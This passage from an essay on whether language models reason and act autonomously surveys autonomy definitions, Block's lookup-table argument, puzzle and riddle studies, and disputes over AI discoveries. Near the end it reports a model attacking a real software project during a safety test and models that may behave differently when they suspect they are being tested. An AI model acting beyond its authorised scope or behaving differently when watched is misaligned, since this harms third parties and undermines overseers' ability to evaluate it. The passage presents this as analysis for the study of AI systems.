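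Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks like a mistake may therefore be a sensible step towards the goal's position on the model's map. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. Since these are only probe results, the model may not use the map.

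Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, doubts that any amount of testing will reveal a fully rational agent. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These numbers are consistent if A and B cannot both be true. But if the model always gives the more likely answer, it contradicts itself by denying A, denying B and affirming "A or B". Goldstein argues that a model must also make inconsistent choices between actions, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each exchange until it was back to the option it started with.

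The argument assumes that the model's probabilities respect the meaning of sentences and that the model is uncertain about which option is preferable. It applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can take its earlier choices into account, so Goldstein suggests that the agent might be the single conversation rather than the underlying model. People also make inconsistent choices, and we still say they have goals, so the argument counts more against ideal rationality than against goal-directedness.

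### Independence in operation, goals and conclusions

A language model might work without supervision, choose its own goals or reach its own conclusions, and it could do any of these without the others. An agent that repairs a program overnight works without supervision, but its user chose the goal. A model that finds an error in a famous mathematician's proof reaches its own conclusion, even if a user assigned the task and watches every step.

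In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They measure it on a scale adapted from one that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0, no autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1, restricted | Carries out a single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight |
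| A.2, partial | Carries out a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions |
| A.4, high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks without oversight or control |

These levels depend as much on how a system is used as on the system itself. The same model could be at A.2 in a company where a programmer has to watch it and at A.4 in one where it works alone on routine repairs. A developer can therefore raise a system's level by removing the supervisor, without improving its reasoning.

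In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls an agent delegated if it acts under a mandate, which is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf that the person can revoke. An agent without a mandate is autonomous. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated, however long it works unattended. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, even though its designers chose the game.

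For Ferreira, an agent can be autonomous even if all its goals came from outside and it has an owner who can switch it off. A language model gets its goals from its training and its instructions. Human goals also have outside origins, including evolution and upbringing, so if any outside origin ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, where a system works out how to achieve a given goal, from autonomy in ends, where it sets its own goals. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested whether this difference affects how people assign responsibility. About 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had caused the losses.

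| Who chose what | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal (making money) and the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

People's judgements changed when the AI chose the means, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. This suggests that people treat choosing the means as enough to make a system a main cause of what happens. The study measured human intuitions, so it doesn't show which systems are autonomous.

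Whether a model reasons for itself depends most on whether it reaches its conclusions independently, an issue that also comes up in disputes over credit for AI discoveries. Philosophers often explain this independence as responsiveness to reasons. Someone is responsive to reasons if they would recognise a good reason to think or act differently and would change course because of it. A man who knows his hands are clean but cannot stop washing them is not responsive in this respect. Kenton and colleagues use a minimal version of this idea when they describe agents as systems "moved by reasons". A more demanding view, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call hierarchical, also requires the ability to reflect on one's own motives, as when someone asks why they eat under stress and resolves to stop.

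Researchers can test responsiveness by checking whether a model's conclusion changes when the evidence changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. The hint experiments partly test this. A professor's opinion is some evidence, so a model that gives it weight may be reasoning well. But the leaked grading code that swayed DeepSeek-R1 in the insulin case gave it no medical or moral reason to change its answer.

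A reasoner can be responsive to reasons without being free from outside influence. A mathematician who follows a valid proof has little choice about what to conclude, but we do not regard her as less independent for that.

### What a system's past adds

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008) that ignores reasons altogether. It asks how much a system's present state tells us about its next state once we know everything its environment has done:

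A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …) = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and I is the conditional mutual information. H is uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an H of 1. The first H is high if the environment does not determine what the system does, which *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls non-heteronomy. The second H is low if the system's state and the environment together determine what happens next. A high score therefore requires that the system, rather than the environment, determine what the system does.

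Suppose a language model writes "heads" or "tails" with equal probability and then repeats that word forever. From the second word on, someone who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about the next word, while someone who also sees the previous word has none. The model's score is the difference, one bit. A theorem prover that runs at temperature zero scores zero because its input already determines every step.

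| System | Uncertainty given the environment's history | Uncertainty given its last state as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first random word | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses a new random word each time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prover at temperature zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prover that picks one of two proofs at random and then writes it out | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These results agree with the original definition only if the system includes both the text the repeater has written and the random number generator. The text must be included because nothing else the network carries over from one word to the next determines what it repeats. If the generator is part of the environment instead, the environment's history determines which word came up, and the score falls to zero.

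*Autonomy* also states that for the formula to work well, the system must not influence its environment, and the two must not interact in a way that makes only their combination determine what happens. The repeater meets these conditions as long as nobody reacts to what it writes. For a system with full control over its environment, *Autonomy* leaves out the environment's history and uses I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), which would also give the repeater one bit.

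The prover's autonomy is zero because the original definition takes the environment's history into account. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives a version that uses only the environment's present state, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ). Suppose a user shows the prover one of eight equally likely problems and then removes it. The present environment no longer reveals which problem it was, so under this version the prover's memory of it counts as three bits of autonomy instead of zero.

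The formula still doesn't properly account for the combined influence of system and environment. Suppose a switch changes position when the environment sends a 1 and stays put when it sends a 0. If the starting position and the signals are random, neither the old position nor the latest signal can be used alone to predict the new position, but together they determine it. Under the formula, the whole bit of information counts as the system's, although the environment contributed just as much.

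More importantly here, systems score higher on the measure when they remember the results of random choices. Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy in this sense and memory, which the repeater illustrates. The prover gains a bit when it picks its proof at random, but its conclusions are no better justified. A model that repeats an arbitrary word scores higher than a prover that rejects a false theorem for the right reason. The measure may be useful for studying how living things maintain themselves, but it does not capture independent judgement.

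### Four systems compared

The table below applies the definitions to an ordinary thermostat, the model that repeats "heads" or "tails", the prover at temperature zero, and a language-model agent that a user has asked to repair a program. Some entries are judgements, because the definitions leave room for interpretation.

| Definition | Thermostat | Coin repeater | Prover | Agent on a delegated task |
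|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Device, since "repeat the last word" describes it fully | Probably an agent, since "find a valid proof" is much simpler than its weights | Agent, if the task predicts its actions better than a list of reactions does |
| Adapts to new consequences (Kenton and colleagues) | No, unless its design process counts | No | Only if it adapts when told that the rules have changed | Yes, if it changes its approach when its tools work differently |
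| Goal-directedness score (MacDermott and colleagues) | Up to ln 2 per decision, for keeping the temperature steady | Zero for anything its words do not affect | High for valid proofs, which few texts are | Above zero if its choices make a working program more likely |
| Uses its abilities (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*) | Trivially | No larger task to test | Fully, if it does as well as its separate skills allow | Often only partly |
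| Level of autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.1 | A.1 at most | A.1 if proving is one task, higher if it is many | A.2 to A.4, depending on supervision |
| No mandate (Ferreira) | Probably not an agent at all | Not an agent | Delegated, if it is an agent | Delegated |
| Means or ends (Miehling and colleagues) | Neither | Neither | Means | Means |
| Responsive to reasons | Only to the temperature | No | Yes, within mathematics | Partly, since irrelevant hints can sway it |
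| Information from its own past (*Autonomy*) | 0 bits if past temperatures fix its state, though it also affects the room | 1 bit | 0 bits | Unclear, because it and its environment influence each other |

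## Whether behaviour can establish autonomous reasoning

Most tests of whether a model reasons consider only what it writes. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, attribute this to the difficulty of seeing inside the models. But many definitions of reasoning and autonomy concern what happens inside a system, which suggests the following argument:

1. Whether a system is an autonomous reasoner depends on its internal organisation.
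2. Any finite record of behaviour could have come from a system without that organisation.
3. So no finite record of behaviour can establish that a system is an autonomous reasoner.

If the argument is sound, no exam result, conversation or mathematical discovery could show that a language model is an autonomous reasoner. A thought experiment by Ned Block and a theorem by the mathematician Edward Moore support the second premise.

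### A machine made of recorded conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, notes that people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine storing this list finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

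This machine would respond sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his moves are evidence only of the grandmasters' skill.

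Block holds that if designers gave a machine general principles of learning and problem solving, and it used them to find its own answers, the intelligence would belong to the machine rather than its designers.

Moore's theorem, from *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), concerns machines that have a finite number of states, and that change state and produce outputs in response to inputs. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some other one. Suppose a machine reports after each digit whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. An experimenter types 20 digits and gets 20 correct reports. A machine that also counts the digits and always reports "odd" from the 21st onwards would pass the same test. A few more digits would reveal the fault, but not in a machine that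 starts doing this only after 1,000 digits.

This result holds only if there is no limit on the rival machine's size. If two machines with at most two states each behave differently, they differ on some string of three digits or fewer. Someone who knows that a machine has at most two states can therefore determine its behaviour by trying all eight strings of three digits, restarting it each time. For machines with up to 100 states, the same method would take 2¹⁹⁹ strings. Nobody could identify a language model this way, but a limit on size can still rule out particular rivals.

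### How large the rival would have to be

One rival explanation is that the model uses a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the table would need an entry for each. Even if only one prompt in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need about 10¹⁷⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too few to hold such a table.

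Block considers this objection and puts the number of possible conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. One possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, but it does not make a lookup table a plausible explanation of any real system.

The argument from behaviour therefore depends on what "establish" means. If it means ruling out every logical possibility, behaviour cannot establish that other people reason, and experiments on activations cannot establish that a model does, because they too produce a finite record. If it means providing strong evidence, the second premise must be that a system without the right organisation could plausibly produce the behaviour, and a lookup table could not plausibly do so.

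A large collection of heuristics is more plausible than a machine of Block's kind. According to Millière and Buckner, language models are not literally such machines, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. But a sceptic can still say that they interpolate, succeeding on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and failing on others. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words.

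The calculation about lookup tables does not rule out such a system, because rules can combine. Thirty rules that each detect one yes-or-no feature can distinguish 2³⁰, or about a billion, kinds of prompt. Othello-GPT seems to work out much of its board by combining local rules.

Behaviour can still be evidence against heuristics if a model solves types of problem that are new to it and that cannot all be solved with the same trick. Suppose a general procedure would solve every such type, and a collection of heuristics would solve each with probability 1/2. Ten successes in a row would then multiply the odds in favour of the general procedure by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But it is hard to find ten such types for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

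A defender of behavioural tests could also add an efficiency condition, so that intelligence means responding sensibly without an exponential explosion in computation. Block answers that a defender who adds this condition has already conceded his point, because it concerns how the system produces its responses. He also imagines a computer that predicts what someone would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body. This computer might avoid the explosion, but Block believes it would not be intelligent.

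This example is less convincing than the table. The computer's states would correspond to the states of the person's brain, and changing them would have corresponding effects. By the standard of causal abstraction, the computer would carry out whatever algorithms the brain does, so it would have the relevant organisation.

### Whether reasoning has to be a matter of organisation

The first premise is also open to dispute. Millière and Buckner describe the view of Cappelen and Dever (2025), who start from our everyday practice of recognising that someone has answered a question and apply it to language models. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of someone with beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that a model answers are also reasons for saying that it has beliefs and intentions, even if we haven't examined its activations.

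The same practice would lead us to say that Block's machine answers questions. Most people would probably take this back once they learned how the machine worked, just as they would stop admiring Jones's chess. This suggests that we ordinarily treat behaviour as evidence of something further. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the practice gives us a strong initial justification, which later findings might overturn, but they would then be accepting that those findings matter. Behaviour also rarely fits only one interpretation, since different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same actions.

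*Behaviorism and psychologism* challenges Block more directly. It accepts that his machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. One possible defect in that behaviour is that the machine could not discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block replies that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who can still reason despite having had no news for 25 years.

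The first premise does not require a reasoner to be organised like a human. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms. He thinks denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism. He claims only that some kinds of process, such as looking up recorded replies, cannot amount to intelligence.

Behaviour is better evidence of autonomy than of reasoning, because an observer can check from outside whether a system works unsupervised and whether its conclusions change with the evidence. The process by which it gets from the evidence to the conclusion is internal.

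Part of the process that produces a reasoning model's answer may take place in the text it writes. Researchers can edit this text, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi study when they corrupted a model's checks and its accuracy changed. They can learn more about the process from such an experiment than from the final answer, even though the experiment uses only inputs and outputs.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge

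Behaviour can reveal some of what a system contains. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its performance is close enough to optimal on a sufficiently diverse set of goals. Anyone who knows the agent's goals and choices can work out this model.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find out whether the robot has learned this figure. The researcher offers it pairs of goals for its next ten attempts and lets it choose which to pursue. Given "at most six openings" and "more than six", a competent robot chooses "more than six", which has a probability of 0.65. Given "at most seven" and "more than seven", it chooses "at most seven", with a probability of 0.62. Because it switches at seven, the researcher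 can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More attempts would give a more precise estimate. By repeating this for other actions and situations, the researcher could reconstruct the robot's model of its whole environment.

A February 2026 paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to randomness and environments the agent cannot fully observe.

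The theorem does not refute the second premise of the argument from behaviour. A table that listed the right choice for every goal would produce the same choices, so the researcher could recover the same model from it. An agent "contains" a model in this sense if the model can be recovered from its choices, whether or not the agent consults it when deciding. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent across a range of goals, which a finite test can only suggest. It does undermine the idea that a broadly capable agent could know nothing about its environment, but it does not show that the agent reasons with that knowledge.

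### Puzzles that were too long or impossible

Sceptics often argue from what models get wrong. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models did well on moderately difficult versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, *A knockout blow for LLMs*, presented the result as support for Subbarao Kambhampati's long-standing criticism of chains of thought.

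Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment counted limits on output as failures of reasoning. The models had to write out every move, and a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the answer would need over 300,000 tokens, several times the models' limit. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the models lost marks for not solving it.

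The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it concerns, but the first explains only part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which would have fitted within the output limit, yet the Apple team reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make its first mistake around move 100. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated both tests. Models still had trouble with about eight disks even when they could work through the moves in stages, but they solved river crossings with over 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

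Even a real failure at ten disks would not show that a model lacked the procedure. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.99 will solve three disks, which take seven moves, 93% of the time, but ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, about 0.003% of the time. A small, constant error rate therefore looks like a sudden collapse when researchers count only perfect solutions. The refusal to write longer chains is harder to explain by such an error rate.

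These models are long out of date. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quoted Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who blamed the Apple results on a quirk of training and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no test results but suggested that repeating the experiment would be interesting. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had already done well on the adapted Tower of Hanoi task.

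### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on problems that only look familiar. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days later, so the riddle has no trick. The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested 100 people.

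| | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better they had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This is strong evidence that the models sometimes retrieved a familiar answer instead of responding to the question as written.

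But all nine models ran without extended reasoning, and the researchers asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the test shows what the models did when they answered almost at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro still handled most of the altered riddles correctly. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The wording may also have misled the models, since "How is this possible?" normally implies that there is something to explain.

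Song and colleagues would call this a robustness failure, in which a small change to a task reveals that performance that seemed adequate was unstable. Such failures are more informative than low scores because they suggest which rule the model was following, though they do not show that it has no other rule.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, propose a more systematic way to vary a problem. They check whether a model's answers respond correctly when a condition changes. Let x mean that a number is divisible by 3 and y that it is divisible by 6, and let x′ and y′ mean that it is not. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that a number divisible by both would no longer be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that a number divisible by neither would become divisible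 by 6 if it were divisible by 3. If meeting the condition can never make y false,

PN = (P(y) − P(y | do(x′))) / P(x, y)

PS = (P(y | do(x)) − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)

Here "do" means that we set the condition ourselves and leave everything else unchanged, such as whether the number is even. Of the numbers from 1 to 400, 66 are divisible by 6, and none would be if we made no number divisible by 3. PN is therefore (66/400 − 0) / (66/400) = 1. If we made every number divisible by 3, the 200 even ones would be divisible by 6. Since 267 numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 6, PS is (200/400 − 66/400) / (267/400), or about 0.50.

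González and Nori then calculated the same quantities from models' answers to ordinary questions and to hypothetical ones, which asked the model to suppose that the condition was different. GPT-4 (2023) came very close to the earlier values, with a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost perfect on ordinary questions about divisibility by 6 but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong, so its answers to the ordinary questions had given too favourable an impression.

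The two probabilities are averages, so mistakes can cancel out. A model that wrongly accepted ten odd numbers and wrongly rejected ten even ones would still have the right PS. González and Nori therefore also define an error rate for individual hypothetical answers. Both measures depend only on behaviour, so a system that had stored all the right answers would pass. They are still useful because a system that has memorised ordinary facts about divisibility is unlikely to have memorised what would follow if 8 were divisible by 3.

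### Whose discovery it was

Solving an open problem is better evidence of reasoning than a high benchmark score, because the solution cannot come from a table of known answers. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a whole network with the least total weight. The problem had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers used GPT-6.2 Astra, and describe their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Their account is good evidence because researchers rarely have a motive to understate their own contribution.

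In other cases, people dispute who deserves the credit. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

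Anthropic's discovery of an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR led to a similar dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

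These disputes are partly about priority, which is not the same as reasoning. A model that found a known result again by working it out would deserve no priority but would still have reasoned. If it received the central idea from a person, it would resemble Jones with his borrowed chess moves, at least for that step. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a record of:

- every message that people sent to the model, with dates, and every document it could read
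- every run, including the failures, and how people or programs chose the successful one
- whatever the training data contained about the problem and the method
- the original chains of thought, and not an edited version

The number of runs matters because a large search can succeed even if each attempt is poor. If 10,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. A proof checker could then pick out the correct proof. We might credit the agents and the checker together with the discovery, but a single success would be weak evidence of how well any one agent reasons. If people picked out the promising attempts, they supplied some of the judgement.

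Companies seldom publish such a record. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous geometry problem. The company released what Quanta Magazine calls a "rewritten summary" of the model's chain of thought. Two human experts had produced the summary with the help of another OpenAI model.

Even without a complete record, a developer could rerun the model with and without a disputed idea in the prompt. Suppose the model finds the proof in 40 of 100 runs with the idea and in 10 of 100 without it. If the idea never prevents a success, the probability that it was necessary for a given success with the idea in the prompt is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 75%. This experiment works only if the idea is not also in the training data, because removing it from there would require retraining the model.

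Even when it is clear who or what deserves credit for a discovery, the process behind it can remain uncertain. Kambhampati acknowledges the achievements of recent models but suspects that they work by "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, writing out steps makes the model more likely to retrieve useful pieces and combine them, and training rewards correct results. But every step of a long, new proof has to fit with the rest. A system that combines retrieved pieces this reliably, and uses each intermediate result to choose the next piece, would meet Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning even if we called its method retrieval.

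### When a model may know that it is being tested

Behavioural tests also rely on a model behaving the same way outside the test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not yet exist. Measurement is harder when a model can recognise a test, because its behaviour then depends partly on what it takes the situation to be.

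In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The model might have acted this way because it thought the target was fictional. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

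This counts against the explanation but does not refute it, because a model that suspects a test has reason to doubt what the prompt tells it. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. It could evidently reach the right conclusion but did not act on it, so in this respect its conduct did not respond to reasons it could recognise.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and more often said that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at noticing tests. To find out which, researchers would have to find the activations that represent being in a test, change them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Looking only at runs in which a model does not mention a test would not be enough, because chains of thought often leave out things that influence what a model does.
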